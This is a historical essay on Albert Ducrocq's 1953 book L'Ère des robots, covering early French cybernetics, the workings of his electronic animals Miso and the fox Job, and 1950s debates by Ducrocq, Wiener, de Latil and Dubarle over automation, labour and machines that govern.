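# Albert Ducrocq's "L'Ère des robots" (1953) and its picture of a society served by robots

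## The book, its author and French cybernetics around 1953

*L'Ère des robots* ("The Age of Robots") is a popular book on automatic machines by the French science writer and electronics specialist Albert Ducrocq (1921–2001). The Paris publisher Julliard published it in 1953. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, had recently caught the French public's attention, and Ducrocq was building small electronic "animals", including his best known, a fox named Job. In his account of these machines, he expected people to leave more and more intellectual operations to calculating machines, while mobile robots did whatever physical tasks people chose to give them.

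The library record for Ducrocq's *L'Ère des robots* (1953) describes a volume of 287 pages, 19 centimetres tall, with photographs, plates and an illustrated cover. That sounds like a book for general readers rather than engineers. The cover appears to show an early version of the fox. The cataloguer filed the book under "Industrie cybernétique", so it probably discusses factories at length, though a subject heading is weak evidence of what Ducrocq argued.

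No full text, table of contents or publisher's notice for the book has turned up online, so this report has to draw Ducrocq's forecast from two related texts. These are his own description of the machines he built and his next book on the subject, *Découverte de la cybernétique* (1955), which Johnson (2014) quotes and summarises at length in *'French' Cybernetics*. Ducrocq's views in the 1955 book may well match those in the 1953 book, but not necessarily in every detail.

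A friend who had known Ducrocq since 1963 reread *L'Ère des robots* in the days after Ducrocq died, and described this in a memoir reprinted in *Centenaire Albert Ducrocq* (2021). He thought he could detect in all of Ducrocq's books the presence of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit thinker who believed that knowledge and consciousness were converging on a final "Omega point". He was surprised to find the same search for transcendence in a book from 1953. This is the impression of a man mourning someone he called his master, but it suggests that the book was about more than circuits and factories.

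### Ducrocq's career

The fullest account of Ducrocq's life is by another admirer, the aerospace historian Philippe Jung, who belonged to the space club Ducrocq founded. Jung (2012), in *Hubert Curien et le Prix Albert Ducrocq*, writes that Ducrocq was born in Versailles, built a radio set as a boy and discovered space travel at an exhibition in Paris in 1937. Jung also says that he entered the École Polytechnique, the elite engineering school, in May 1940, but this is uncertain because at least one other biographical notice mentions only the Paris faculty and the school of political science. Ducrocq took a science degree in Paris in November 1944, in physics, mechanics and differential calculus, and then took courses in political science. He next prepared a thesis on atomic physics with Louis de Broglie, who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1929 and would soon lend his name to French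 cybernetics.

Ducrocq's first subjects were rockets and the atom. In May 1946, aged 24, he lectured at the Sorbonne on "the atomic engine", and the press took notice. He published a book on interplanetary travel in 1947, then one on Germany's secret weapons, then *Les armes de demain* ("The Weapons of Tomorrow") in 1949. By 1948 he was also writing for popular science magazines. Jung dates Ducrocq's enthusiasm for the transistor and for cybernetics to 1949, and describes cybernetics as one of the transistor's applications. This is wrong, since cybernetics is a body of ideas that needs no particular component, but it may convey how a young electronics man saw the subject at the time.

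Ducrocq, by now a consulting engineer, built a text-composing machine called Calliope in 1952. That year he also published *Appareils et Cerveaux électroniques* ("Electronic Devices and Brains"), a 177-page book in Hachette's series "Bibliothèque des Merveilles" ("Library of Wonders"). In 1953 he published *L'Ère des robots* and showed the fox to the French president, Vincent Auriol, at the SICOB trade show. Jung credits the fox with making Ducrocq an international celebrity. By 1957 Ducrocq was president of a national federation for automation, which brought him an invitation to the Moscow institute where the first Soviet computers were built.

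In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the radio station Europe 1 hired Ducrocq to explain it. Most French people who remember him know him as the voice that covered the space race, including the Moon landing of 1969. He wrote a long space column for the weekly *Air & Cosmos* from its founding in 1963, and started the Cosmos Club de France the same year. When he died, the French space agency CNES noted that he was the only French person to have interviewed the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin. He did not give up cybernetics, though, and used the word again in the title of *Cybernétique et univers* (1963), the first part of a trilogy that covered matter, then life, then mankind.

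Ducrocq was a scientifically trained writer who was keenly interested in what was coming next but did not always predict it correctly. In March 1969, less than four months before the Moon landing, he titled a column "Les jeux ne sont pas faits" ("The game is not yet decided"), though Apollo 9 had just successfully rehearsed the mission in Earth orbit. Even Jung calls this an inexplicable misfire.

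### Cybernetics, feedback and servo-control

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave cybernetics its name in 1948, taking it from the Greek *kubernētēs*, "steersman". He proposed that certain machines and living bodies pursue goals in the same way, by taking in information about their progress and using it to adjust what they do next.

Suppose someone sets a household thermostat to 20 degrees when the room is at 18. The device compares the two figures, and the difference closes a switch that starts the boiler. When the room reaches 20 degrees, the switch opens. If somebody then opens a window, the temperature falls and the boiler comes on again. The thermostat cannot detect the open window and doesn't need to, because it responds only to the room's temperature, whatever caused the change.

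This is feedback, in which information about a system's result returns to its input so that the system can correct deviations from the goal. A boiler on a timer has no feedback, because it burns from six to eight every morning whatever the weather.

Servo-control, in French *asservissement*, is a different idea. It means that a weak command signal controls a powerful mechanism. In the boiler, a small current through the thermostat's switch controls a burner that heats a house. The mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud explained the word through its Latin root, *servus*, "slave", saying that the master gives the orders and the slave gets tired. Johnson reports that Ducrocq gave a grimmer example in 1955, describing how the light of a candle, falling on a photoelectric cell connected to suitable amplifiers and relays, could set off a hydrogen bomb.

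Neither the candle nor the boiler on a clock involves feedback, because the command goes one way and nothing comes back to correct it. In the 1955 book, Ducrocq spoke of "real" *asservissement*, in the cybernetic sense, only where there is a feedback loop. The distinction matters for any forecast about work because feedback may remove the need for a person to stand by and notice when a machine goes wrong.

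The word "control" posed a further difficulty for French readers. The French *contrôle* ordinarily means checking something after it has happened, as a ticket inspector does, whereas the English word also means directing it. French authors therefore replaced Wiener's single term with several, using *commande* for the order that goes out, *asservissement* for the subordination of one mechanism to another, and *régulation* for keeping a system steady. *Asservissement*, whose root refers to slavery, became a central term in the subject. Johnson argues that using several terms left French cybernetics with a more scattered vocabulary than the American original.

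Computers were, oddly, marginal to French cybernetics at this time. The science writer Pierre de Latil held that a calculating machine was automatic but not properly cybernetic, because it followed a rigid programme however fast it ran. Johnson points to a similar passage in Ducrocq's 1955 book. A reader of a French book about robots in the early 1950s would have found the thermostat and the automatic pilot more central to the subject than the "electronic brain".

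### How the subject reached France

The founding book of cybernetics, a field usually thought of as American, was commissioned in Paris. Wiener came to France in the spring of 1947 for a mathematical congress in Nancy. In Paris he met Enrique Freymann, head of the publishing house Hermann, who asked him for a book. According to Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010), Wiener wrote the manuscript in Mexico that summer and delivered it in the autumn. The press of his own university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then tried to recover the rights, and the two houses agreed to publish jointly. *Cybernetics* appeared on 22 October 1948 and went through five reprintings in six months, although it mixed hard mathematics with philosophy and was available only in English. A French translation came out only in 2014.

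Most French readers first learned about cybernetics second-hand. Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, was the first to explain it to them, in an article in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948 that raised the prospect of a machine that governs. Wiener's second and more accessible book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, came out in French in 1952 as *Cybernétique et société*.

Robert Vallée, a young engineer, founded the Cercle d'études cybernétiques, and de Broglie, Ducrocq's former teacher, was its president. Historians disagree about whether it began in 1949 or 1950. *Professor Robert Vallée*, a profile in the journal *Kybernetes*, gives 1950, as does Triclot. Johnson gives 1949, as does the title of a chapter in a history of French cybernetics, *Le Cercle d'études cybernétiques (1949-1953)* (2018). Ducrocq was a member, as were de Latil, Guilbaud, Dubarle and Louis Couffignal, the pioneer of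 French calculating machines. Ducrocq, a science journalist, therefore belonged to the same small group as the people he was writing about. The Cercle ran a first series of lectures in the spring of 1950 and held fourteen sessions between 1951 and 1953.

A much larger meeting, the conference *Les machines à calculer et la pensée humaine* (1951) ("Calculating Machines and Human Thought"), ran from 8 to 13 January 1951, according to its programme. Couffignal organised it for the CNRS, the French national research organisation. Mouyssinat (2019), in *Naissance de l'intelligence artificielle*, counts 268 participants and 38 papers. Wiener spoke, as did the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, who described a device that restored its own equilibrium after a disturbance. The British neurophysiologist Grey Walter presented his electronic tortoises. Warren McCulloch, who also spoke, complained about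 the conference title, saying that brains were calculating machines but that the ones people had invented were not yet brains.

During the discussions, Couffignal was already proposing to define a machine as a set of material parts, inanimate or even animate, whose purpose is to replace man in an operation that man has defined beforehand. He had real jobs in mind. Triclot quotes him elsewhere as saying that his own machine would replace a calculating office, meaning a team of human calculators. Five such calculators, all women, were in the audience in 1951. They worked at the Institut Blaise Pascal, where Couffignal was building the machine.

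The proceedings of the conference filled 570 pages and did not appear until 1953, the year of *L'Ère des robots*. By then the general public had easier books to choose from:

| Year | Author | Title | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Couffignal | *Les machines à penser* | Minuit |
| 1952 | Ducrocq | *Appareils et Cerveaux électroniques* | Hachette |
| 1953 | Ducrocq | *L'Ère des robots* | Julliard |
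| 1953 | de Latil | *La Pensée artificielle* | Gallimard |
| 1953 | Sainte-Laguë | *De l'homme au robot* | Fayard |
| 1954 | Guilbaud | *La cybernétique* | Presses universitaires de France |
| 1954 | Ruyer | *La cybernétique ou l'origine de l'information* | Flammarion |
| 1955 | Ducrocq | *Découverte de la cybernétique* | Julliard |

The books were meant for different readers. In his 333-page *Introduction à la Cybernétique* (1953), better known as *La Pensée artificielle*, de Latil tried to classify every machine by its degree of independence. Guilbaud's *La cybernétique* (1954) was a pocket guide in the "Que sais-je?" series, with a lot on the mathematics of messages. Raymond Ruyer was a philosopher and a critic of cybernetics. Sainte-Laguë's *De l'homme au robot* (1953) ("From Man to Robot") was published three years after his death and, like Ducrocq's book, used the word "robot" in its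 title to attract buyers. Triclot calls de Latil's the first book on cybernetics in France. This is true only if both 1952 titles are excluded, and the library that owns Ducrocq's lists it under cybernetics.

### A schoolboy's tortoise

Some readers wanted to build the machines themselves. *Science et Vie* magazine had described Grey Walter's tortoises, small wheeled devices that steered towards light and found their way around obstacles. Paul-Alain Amouriq, a pupil at the Lycée Louis-le-Grand in Paris, read the magazine's description and finished his own tortoise in late 1951, when he was seventeen. He made about four trial versions from Meccano, the metal construction toy, and had help with the final one from an engineer and from the electrical instrument firm that his father directed. De Latil went to see it and wrote about it in *Science et Vie* in March 1954. The web page *1951 – La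 Tortue Cybernetique* (2009) reproduces the article.

The machine had three wheels, two photoelectric cells for eyes, and very sensitive relays instead of radio valves. The sum of the currents from the two cells measured the brightness of the light, while the difference between them measured its direction and drove the steering motor. The steering used the same feedback loop as the thermostat, but regulated direction instead of temperature. If the right-hand cell received more light, the tortoise turned right until the two currents balanced, then overshot slightly and turned back, so it approached a lamp in small zigzags.

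The tortoise's other behaviour had equally simple causes. In the dark it moved forward slowly with a small lamp lit, and when the light grew too strong, it backed away. A collision stalled the driving motor, and the resulting surge in current threw the machine into reverse for five or six seconds. One effect was an accident caused by a defect in the cells. They lost sensitivity after a while in the light, so the tortoise went a little closer to a bright lamp each time. De Latil, an experienced science writer, described this as an animal partly mastering its urge to retreat.

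De Latil judged this the best built of the artificial animals, which included Ducrocq's, and the only one not made from Meccano. Amouriq once met Ducrocq and his partner at an exhibition. He recalled in 2009 that their fox was very slow and that he never saw it move more than a few centimetres.

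## How Ducrocq's electronic animals sensed, remembered and chose

Amouriq's tortoise reacted only to what was in front of it. Ducrocq wanted his machines to also take their past into account, and he thought a machine that did would be an elementary artificial brain. He explained how his machines worked in a long technical article, which the history site Cybernetic Zoo reproduces in French on its page *1951-54*.

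The article's original place of publication is unclear. It has section headings and ends with Ducrocq's name, like a magazine piece. It describes transistors the size of a gramophone needle as a future development, so it probably dates from the early or mid-1950s. It may share material with *L'Ère des robots*, but nothing proves it comes from the book.

The 1953 book covers at least one of the machines, Miso 1. The blog post *philidog, miso and more vehicles* shows a photograph of it from the book, with a caption describing twelve sensors around the edge and four wheels kept parallel by chains. Both details also appear in the article. The blogger, who had a copy of the book, found it very odd and very optimistic. Its subjects include the periodic table as a memory system, the universe as a machine and a universal language built on binary numbers. According to the jacket flap, man appeared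 on Earth only in the eighteenth century, apart from a few amazing precursors, and children populated the planet before then.

### The tortoise and the reflex

Ducrocq started from Grey Walter's tortoises. He wrote that a perception automatically triggers an action in them, as in the human reflexes that pass through the spinal cord without reaching the brain. He put an older machine, Philidog, in the same class. Henry Piraux of the Philips company had shown this electric dog in Paris in the late 1920s. Each of its photoelectric eyes switched on a motor, so it followed a torch, and a horn "barked" when the light came too close.

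Walter used the same word in "The Design of M. Speculatrix", an appendix to his book *The Living Brain* (1953), where he called the tortoise "a model of elementary reflex behaviour". It had two sense organs, two motors and two electronic valves (the vacuum tubes that amplified signals before transistors), which stood for nerve cells. In the dark, the steering motor continuously turned the front wheel and the photoelectric cell while the tortoise crept forward in loops. A moderate light stopped the steering and put the driving motor on full speed, so the tortoise headed for the light. A very bright light restarted the steering at half speed, and the tortoise swerved away.

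When the shell hit something, a contact connected the amplifier's output back to its input. The circuit then oscillated, which made the tortoise alternately turn and push until it was free. While oscillating, the circuit could not amplify the signal from the photoelectric cell, so the tortoise did not respond to light during a collision. Touch therefore took priority over sight, though no part of the machine compared the two.

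The tortoise could even appear to choose. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) prints notes from around 1960 in which Walter discusses a tortoise facing two equal lights. It does not get stuck between them, because its rotating cell detects one light before the other, which breaks the tie. Walter concluded that the capacity for choice needs no "mysterious power, only an ability to change a point of view". Ducrocq therefore had to show that his machines did more than this.

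### Miso's disc

Ducrocq built the first Miso from Meccano. De Latil dated it to 1952, while the blog post with the photograph gives 1950. The name comes from the Greek for hatred, because the machine shunned every object it approached, including one in its maker's hand. De Latil remarked that it would be easy to turn the machine into a "Philo", which would be drawn to objects.

Miso detected objects without touching them, on the principle of a mine detector. Each of its twelve sensors was a metal plate wired to a valve. When a hand, or anything else that was not a perfect insulator, came near the plate, the current through the valve changed and tripped a relay, an electrically operated switch. Only the five or six plates facing the direction of travel were active at a time. If one of them responded, Miso stopped immediately and pivoted until the way ahead was clear. Ducrocq noted that this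 looked quite spectacular to people who did not know how it worked. Later versions also had touch contacts, for insulating objects that the plates missed, and a feeler that detected steep slopes.

Ducrocq thought the most interesting addition was what he called a "decision organ". Walter's tortoise always turned the same way at an obstacle, but the later Misos could turn left or right. A metal disc moved one way when the machine turned right and the other way when it turned left, so its position showed the net turn so far. A contact on the disc set the direction of the next turn. If Miso had turned 50 degrees right at the first obstacle and 30 degrees left at the second, it would turn left at the third, because it had turned less in that direction. Ducrocq explained this by saying that the machine "does not like" turning, and that a right turn is a bad memory for it.

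Miso's steering can be described more plainly as feedback, like that of Amouriq's tortoise. The disc stores one number, the difference between Miso's right and left turns, which is also the angle between its present and original courses. After turning 50 degrees right and 30 left, Miso is heading 20 degrees to the right of its original course, and the rule tends to bring it back.

Ducrocq then complicated the rule with what he called a "habit". Each turn moved the disc an extra 10 degrees, whatever its size. His word for this surcharge, *prise en charge*, is also the French term for the fixed charge at the start of a taxi ride. Three right turns of 15, 20 and 15 degrees make 50 degrees, but count as 80 with three surcharges. A single left turn of 60 degrees counts as 70. Miso therefore turns left next, though without the surcharge it would have turned right. The turns could have come in this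 order:

| Turn | Disc without surcharge | Disc with surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Right 15 | 15 right | 25 right |
| Left 60 | 45 left | 45 left |
| Right 20 | 25 left | 15 left |
| Right 15 | 10 left | 10 right |
| Next turn | Right | Left |

With the surcharge, many small turns count for more than one large turn of the same total, so the disc measures more than Miso's course. It is a real memory, though a very small one, and does not record where the obstacles were or in what order Miso met them.

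Much less is known about the next three machines, Barbara, Cesare and Felapton. Photographs suggest they were close to Walter's design, with three wheels and a shell that detected collisions, but had two photoelectric cells instead of one. The machines' names are mnemonics that medieval students learned for valid forms of argument, in which the vowels stand for types of statement. The three a's in Barbara, for example, mean that both premises and the conclusion have the form "all X are Y".

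### The fox's senses

Job, the fox, was the most elaborate of Ducrocq's electronic animals. *a cybernetic zoo*, an illustrated survey of early artificial animals, reports that it was made from a fox skin, some Meccano parts and many sensors, and that Ducrocq built at least two foxes between 1950 and 1953. The Musée des Arts et Métiers, a technology museum in Paris, later acquired Job.

The fox weighed 4 kilograms and ran on three wheels. A main switch sent the battery's current either to the driving motor, which moved the fox, or to an exploration motor, which swept its head through 180 degrees. Ducrocq chose a strong driving motor so that the fox would not be tedious to watch. But the fox stood still whenever it searched, which may be why Amouriq hardly saw it move.

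Ducrocq gave the fox five senses:

| Sense | Device | What it acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Two photoelectric cells with blinkers | First valve |
| Hearing | A microphone with an amplifier | First valve |
| Orientation | A variable resistor in the neck, moved by the head | Second valve |
| Touch | Electrical contacts in the head | Main switch, directly |
| "Smell" | A metal plate in the muzzle, like Miso's sensors | Main switch, through its own relay, and the memory circuit |

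The "smell" detected nearby objects. The pair of eyes was meant to give some sense of depth. A single cell cannot distinguish a lamp from another four times as strong and twice as far away, because both look equally bright (Ducrocq's text has "half" the distance, which must be a slip). Two cells with blinkers can tell them apart to some extent, because the direction of the light also affects them.

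Touch took priority, as in the tortoise, because a fox that has hit a wall must stop regardless of what it sees or hears. Ducrocq classed this as a reflex. Sight, hearing and orientation worked together. The currents from the two valves passed through the same sensitive relay, and their total determined whether the fox walked or searched. Ducrocq wrote that this combination reproduced judgement.

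His example depends on the relay staying closed until the current fell to 0.50 milliamperes, but then needing 1 milliampere to close again. Suppose the relay is closed and the fox sees a light that gives a current of 0.51, so it keeps walking. A faint sound then briefly pushes the current below 0.50, and the relay opens. When the sound ends, the current returns to 0.51, which is too little to close the relay, so the fox stays where it is and searches.

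At 0.51 milliamperes, the fox may be either walking or searching, depending on what happened before. Many household thermostats have a similar gap to keep the boiler from switching on and off every few seconds. Ducrocq also adjusted the amplifiers to make these borderline cases easy to produce for an audience.

### A memory without records

Ducrocq considered the essential element of a brain to be what he called integrative memory. This kind of memory keeps only the combined effect of a series of signals, whereas a gramophone record or a magnetic wire stores the signals and plays them back in order. He compared it to a surface that starts out flat and takes a small dent from every event. A person's mentality is the shape of the surface after a lifetime of dents, though the person has forgotten the details of each event.

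In the fox, the character motor, or *caractériel*, did this. It was wired in series with the exploration motor, so it could run whenever the fox was searching. As it turned, it changed a voltage on the second valve, which let current through easily when the voltage was high and blocked it when the voltage was low. The fox's perceptions therefore both directed its movements and altered the settings of its amplifiers.

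To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a lamp produces 0.30 milliamperes in the first valve and the second valve adds 0.21, for a total of 0.51, and the fox walks. By the next day the character motor has turned a little, and the second valve adds only 0.18. The same lamp, with the fox's head in the same position, now gives a total of 0.48, and the fox stops. Ducrocq explained such changes by saying that the fox had "lived" in the meantime.

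The character motor did not run all the time, because three contacts could bypass it: one operated by the motor itself after it had run for a certain time, one by the fox's rear wheels and one by the "smell" relay. The fox's character was then fixed, Ducrocq wrote, apart from "variations of mood". These came from the battery, whose voltage also affected the second valve and fell as the battery ran down or the motors drew more power. An observer who saw the fox respond differently than before therefore could not tell whether its memory had changed or its battery voltage had dropped.

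The second valve was most sensitive when the fox's head pointed straight ahead and least sensitive when the head was fully turned. Ducrocq concluded that the fox relied mainly on its memory when it looked ahead and mainly on its perceptions when it looked to the side. He compared this with human temperaments, which in his view ranged from the hedonist to the contemplative.

Ducrocq also believed that the brain took in information only in brief moments, ten to twelve times a second, and worked in isolation between them. To imitate this, he fitted the fox with contacts that closed after every three and every six turns of a rear wheel. When both were closed, the circuit cut off all the senses and started the exploration and character motors. The head swept round blindly until it hit something or reached the end of its travel, and then the senses came back. Since the head was usually fully turned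 by then, the influence of the past was at its weakest, and Ducrocq wrote that the fox saw the world with a new mind. The interruptions depended on distance rather than time, however, so they only loosely resembled the brain's rhythm.

### Was it judgement?

Ducrocq put "decided" and "lived" in quotation marks, but he wrote of the fox's judgement and character without them. His standard was that each decision should result from present impressions combined with stored memories. The fox met this standard, but so would an old thermostat whose spring has slackened with use, because its response to the present temperature also depends on its past, and nobody would say that a thermostat had judgement.

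The fox had no way to improve its behaviour through experience. Ducrocq described nothing that would move the character motor one way after a success and the other way after a failure. The motor ran even while the senses were cut off, so its position depended as much on how long it had been running as on anything the fox had met, which is drift rather than learning. Other machines of the time did learn in a modest way. In 1937 the American Thomas Ross described one that ran through a maze with twelve forks and, on its second run, avoided every blind passage it had entered on the first. It did this by recording particular events, a kind of memory Ducrocq thought less brain-like.

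Watching the fox would not have settled the matter. One description of a tortoise getting round an obstacle credited it with a short memory of the collision. Holland compared this description with a photograph of what was probably the same run. The path was consistent with such a memory but did not prove it. Holland also found that a BBC newsreel showed part of the tortoises' performance at double speed, and that somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering to get a straight run home. The only records of the fox are a few film clips, Amouriq's recollection and Ducrocq's own account.

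Ducrocq's choice of words was disputed even then. Johnson reports that de Latil thought it a mistake to credit machines with memory, judgement or imagination, though he expected the study of machines to change how people understood their own minds. Boulanger went further than Ducrocq, telling newspaper readers in *Cybernetics Bring Machines To Life* (1956) that machines could already reason and make decisions, and no longer depended on their constructors. The fox, however, did depend on its constructor, who had set every threshold in it.

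Ducrocq himself called the fox an elementary scale model. He compared its two photoelectric cells with the 140 million cells of the human retina, and its handful of valves with the brain's some 10 billion neurons (his figures). Walter had used the same figure for the brain, but he suspected that its abilities came less from the number of its parts than from the richness of their connections. He estimated that a thousand elements could be connected in about 10^300,000 ways. If he was right, a small machine might do a great deal, but the fox had few connections as well as few parts.

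Valves were already down to the size of a pea, and Ducrocq hoped that smaller components would soon let engineers build electronic brains no bigger than human ones. Such brains would make his own "bricolage" look disconcertingly poor. He valued artificial animals as a way to study the nervous system, but above all as the forerunners of a population of robot slaves.

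## How machines would replace workers, and who would command them

Ducrocq ended his article on the fox by forecasting that calculating machines would do intellectual work and mobile robots would do physical work. He wrote that the robots would inevitably fill the earth and develop the formula of his artificial animals into the most varied breeds. They would be "un peuple d'esclaves" (a people of slaves), doing whatever man told them to.

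Ducrocq set no date for this and did not explain whom he meant by "man". In a factory, the person who chooses the tasks is rarely the person who does them, but Ducrocq treated mankind as the single owner of its robot slaves. He left open whether a worker replaced by a robot would become one of the masters or simply lose his wages.

Ducrocq made a fuller argument in the chapter "Destinée des machines" ("The Destiny of Machines") of *Découverte de la cybernétique* (1955). Johnson reports that the chapter traces the machine back to the human body.

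### From the flint to the self-regulating factory

Even walking on two legs takes a good deal of communication and control, but the body alone can do little to the material world. Early humans picked up sharp flints, then copied and improved them to make tools. For Ducrocq, a tool lets a person apply energy selectively to whatever they are governing, as a knife does with energy from the arm.

A machine converts energy into a form that can do a particular job. Until the end of the eighteenth century, the energy came from people or from nature, as in a windmill. Steam engines and later electric motors removed this dependence, and machine tools multiplied. Engineers also linked a machine's movements so that one command could start a programme of them.

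Every joint in a mechanical chain has a little play. If ten joints are each loose by 0.05 millimetres, the tool at the far end may be half a millimetre out. Manufacturers who needed more precision had to break up the chain and put people back into it. These workers no longer supplied the muscle power. Ducrocq wrote that they watched the work and ordered whatever movements would correct the machine's errors.

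Ducrocq thought it demeaning to use a person as a link in a feedback loop, which had seemed necessary only because nobody could see another way to do the work. In his view, electronics now provided one, and the second half of the twentieth century would bring "la vraie libération" ("the true liberation"). People had already stopped serving as motors and would now stop serving as helmsmen too. This would be the age of the *usine asservie*, the self-regulating factory, in which machines monitor the work and correct its errors.

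### Captain, pilot and helmsman

The word "helmsman" comes from Ducrocq's picture of control as a ship with three posts. The captain chooses the destination. The pilot works out the course, notices when the ship drifts and orders corrections, which the helmsman carries out. Guilbaud had used the same image a year earlier, borrowing it from the eighteenth-century navigator Bougainville. Ducrocq added that in private life one person often fills all three posts, which makes human action remarkably flexible.

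Suppose a customer orders steel sheet 2 millimetres thick. A smith with a hammer supplies the force, checks the thickness and strikes again where the metal is too thick.

In a steam-powered mill, an engine turns two rollers that squeeze a steel strip. A worker measures the strip, finds it is 2.06 millimetres thick and tightens a screw to bring the rollers closer. The rollers spring apart a little under the load, so the strip thins only to 2.02 millimetres, and the worker tightens the screw again.

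A self-regulating mill runs the same loop without a person: a gauge measures the strip, a circuit compares the reading with 2.00, and a small motor turns the screw.

| | Hammer | Steam-powered mill | Self-regulating mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the force | Smith | Steam engine | Electric motor |
| Helmsman: makes the adjustment | Smith | Worker | Screw motor |
| Pilot: measures and orders corrections | Smith | Worker | Gauge and circuit |
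| Captain: sets the thickness | Customer | Manager | Manager |

The worker in the steam-powered mill does the helmsman's job with his hand on the screw and the pilot's job with his eyes. Ducrocq wrote only that people would stop being helmsmen, but his self-regulating factory would also replace them as pilots. That would leave only the job of captain, which the worker never held.

Ducrocq saw the same change in aviation. In 1930, flying was still an art, and a pilot handled an aircraft much as a rider handles a horse. By 1955, pilots worked through radar and other electronic equipment, both in the aircraft and on the ground. The automatic pilot had a harder task than the gauge in the mill. An aircraft moves in three dimensions, and a deviation in one axis produces a deviation in another, so the automatic pilot had to correct several linked errors together, while the crew still chose where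 to go.

The computer fitted this scheme less well because its programme was fixed, but it could clearly do some of the pilot's calculations. Ducrocq took computers seriously enough to end his book with a twenty-page guide to the world's calculating machines. He predicted that the number of computers in use worldwide would double every two years.

### Where the helmsmen would go

A mill with forty workers and one manager would not need all forty-one people to command its machines. As Johnson reports it, Ducrocq explains what work robots would free people from, but not how those people would then earn a living.

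Wiener (1950) had addressed this question in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. In the revised edition of 1954, he described a car factory run by a computer. Photoelectric cells, thermometers and thickness gauges would serve as its sense organs, and motors and clutches as its muscles. Spots of paint could guide a drill to roughly the right place on a car frame, and contact with a smooth metal surface would then position it exactly. Wiener thought that a computer good enough for factory control might cost only a few thousand dollars once it was made in quantity.

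Ducrocq expected machines to replace office workers as well as manual workers wherever the job consisted of low-level judgements. He thought corner groceries and garages would keep their workers, because they were too small to pay for the equipment or their work was too varied. He guessed that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to become established, or less than five if there was another major war.

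Wiener also compared machines to slaves, but he was thinking of the people who would have to compete with them. He called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor". If a machine costs the equivalent of one dollar an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person two for the same job. Wiener predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". He had already made the comparison to slaves in 1948, in a passage from *Cybernetics* that Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reproduces. There he granted that mechanical slavery avoids the demoralising effects of human cruelty.

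Like Ducrocq, Wiener found repetitive factory jobs deadly, and he thought that losing them might eventually give people the leisure they needed to develop fully. But he worried about the transition, because he expected industrialists to take quick profits and leave the public to deal with the consequences. By 1954 he was a little less gloomy, having met business managers who seemed aware of the danger.

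Wiener's warning about unemployment appeared in French in 1952, a year before *L'Ère des robots*. Faucher, an economist at Université Laval in Quebec, cited the French translation in 1956. He presented Wiener's view and that of a Ford Motor Company vice-president as two extreme and opposing opinions.

### What was left for the captain

In the 1955 book, Ducrocq wrote that the machine, having entered the circuit at the level of servo-control, meant to work its way up and occupy every post in the scheme. Taken literally, that includes the captain's post as well as the helmsman's. This is hard to reconcile with his description of a people of slaves that does whatever man tells it to. The two statements come from different texts, and Ducrocq may never have compared them.

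They can be partly reconciled. Guilbaud noted that many devices develop into a hierarchy of controls, each subordinate to another. In the steel mill, a second machine could use the order book and the warehouse stock to set the thickness. It would be captain to the rollers, but a manager would still set its goal of keeping customers supplied at the lowest cost. Each time a machine takes over a captain's post, the human captain moves up a level and makes fewer but larger decisions.

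The only task left at the top is to choose the purpose. Wiener called the ability to do this "know-what", as opposed to know-how, and thought the United States had too little of it. His example was a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano because the mechanism fascinated him, though he had no particular interest in the music.

Ducrocq's example of a candle setting off a hydrogen bomb through a photoelectric cell and relays shows how much can depend on such a choice. A burning candle gives off about 80 watts, and would take roughly 17 million years to release as much energy as the hydrogen device that the United States tested in 1952.

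In one sense this is perfect obedience, and the person holding the candle is in complete command. But unlike soldiers, relays cannot question or refuse an order. The photoelectric cell would respond to any light of the same brightness, whoever was holding it and whether or not they meant to give an order. The human master of such a system needs to be right the first time, because nobody can correct the result afterwards.

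In *La Pensée artificielle* (1953), de Latil had dismissed the fear that thinking machines would rule people. He argued that at every stage of automation, people delegate the programme to the machine and set the limits within which it operates. He called the machine a "recorder of thought". This description fits the steel mill well, because an engineer has worked out in advance what to do when the strip is too thick, and the circuit applies his reasoning each time.

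The argument is weaker for a machine that changes its own programme. Wiener's factory computer could make itself a new control tape from what happened while it ran. He also warned that a chess machine that could learn might change without notice into a machine doing a totally different task, unless its designers built in the rules of chess as fixed constraints. People would still have delegated the original programme, but they could no longer predict from it what the machine would do.

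The speed of machines makes this worse. Wiener pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine may finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so. People can criticise it in theory, but their criticism may come too late to be useful. De Latil was right about who gives the first order, but he did not show that this person can always take it back.

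### A machine that governs

Dubarle had already imagined giving a machine the highest position of command in a December 1948 *Le Monde* article, reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre, French opponents of rule by technology. He began with simpler devices, such as the predictors that calculated for anti-aircraft gunners where a plane would probably be next. He then asked whether a machine could collect information on production and markets, combine it with average human psychology and calculate how a situation would probably develop. Such a machine might also work out the best decision, as a chess machine does.

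He treated politics as a game in the mathematician John von Neumann's sense, with many players and incomplete rules. A state that owned the governing machine would be the best-informed player in every field and the only one able to coordinate them all. Without using violence, it could offer everyone else a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan.

Dubarle saw serious obstacles, because in politics people react to each result, and their reactions change the rules of the game. The Gallup poll had just failed to predict Harry Truman's victory in the American presidential election. Dubarle thought such predictions could be stable only if most of the players were unaware enough for skilled players to exploit them, or were willing to leave the decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state that used deliberate injustice to secure the "statistical happiness" of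 the masses, and suggested that the builders of cybernetics recruit some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

Wiener quoted the article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He thought the machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared that a group of people would use it to control everyone else, or that leaders would adopt political methods as narrow as if a machine had invented them. He believed something of the kind was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, where planners were applying game theory to strategy. He also took seriously the American engineer Claude Shannon's suggestion that a chess machine might be a first step towards a machine that evaluated military situations.

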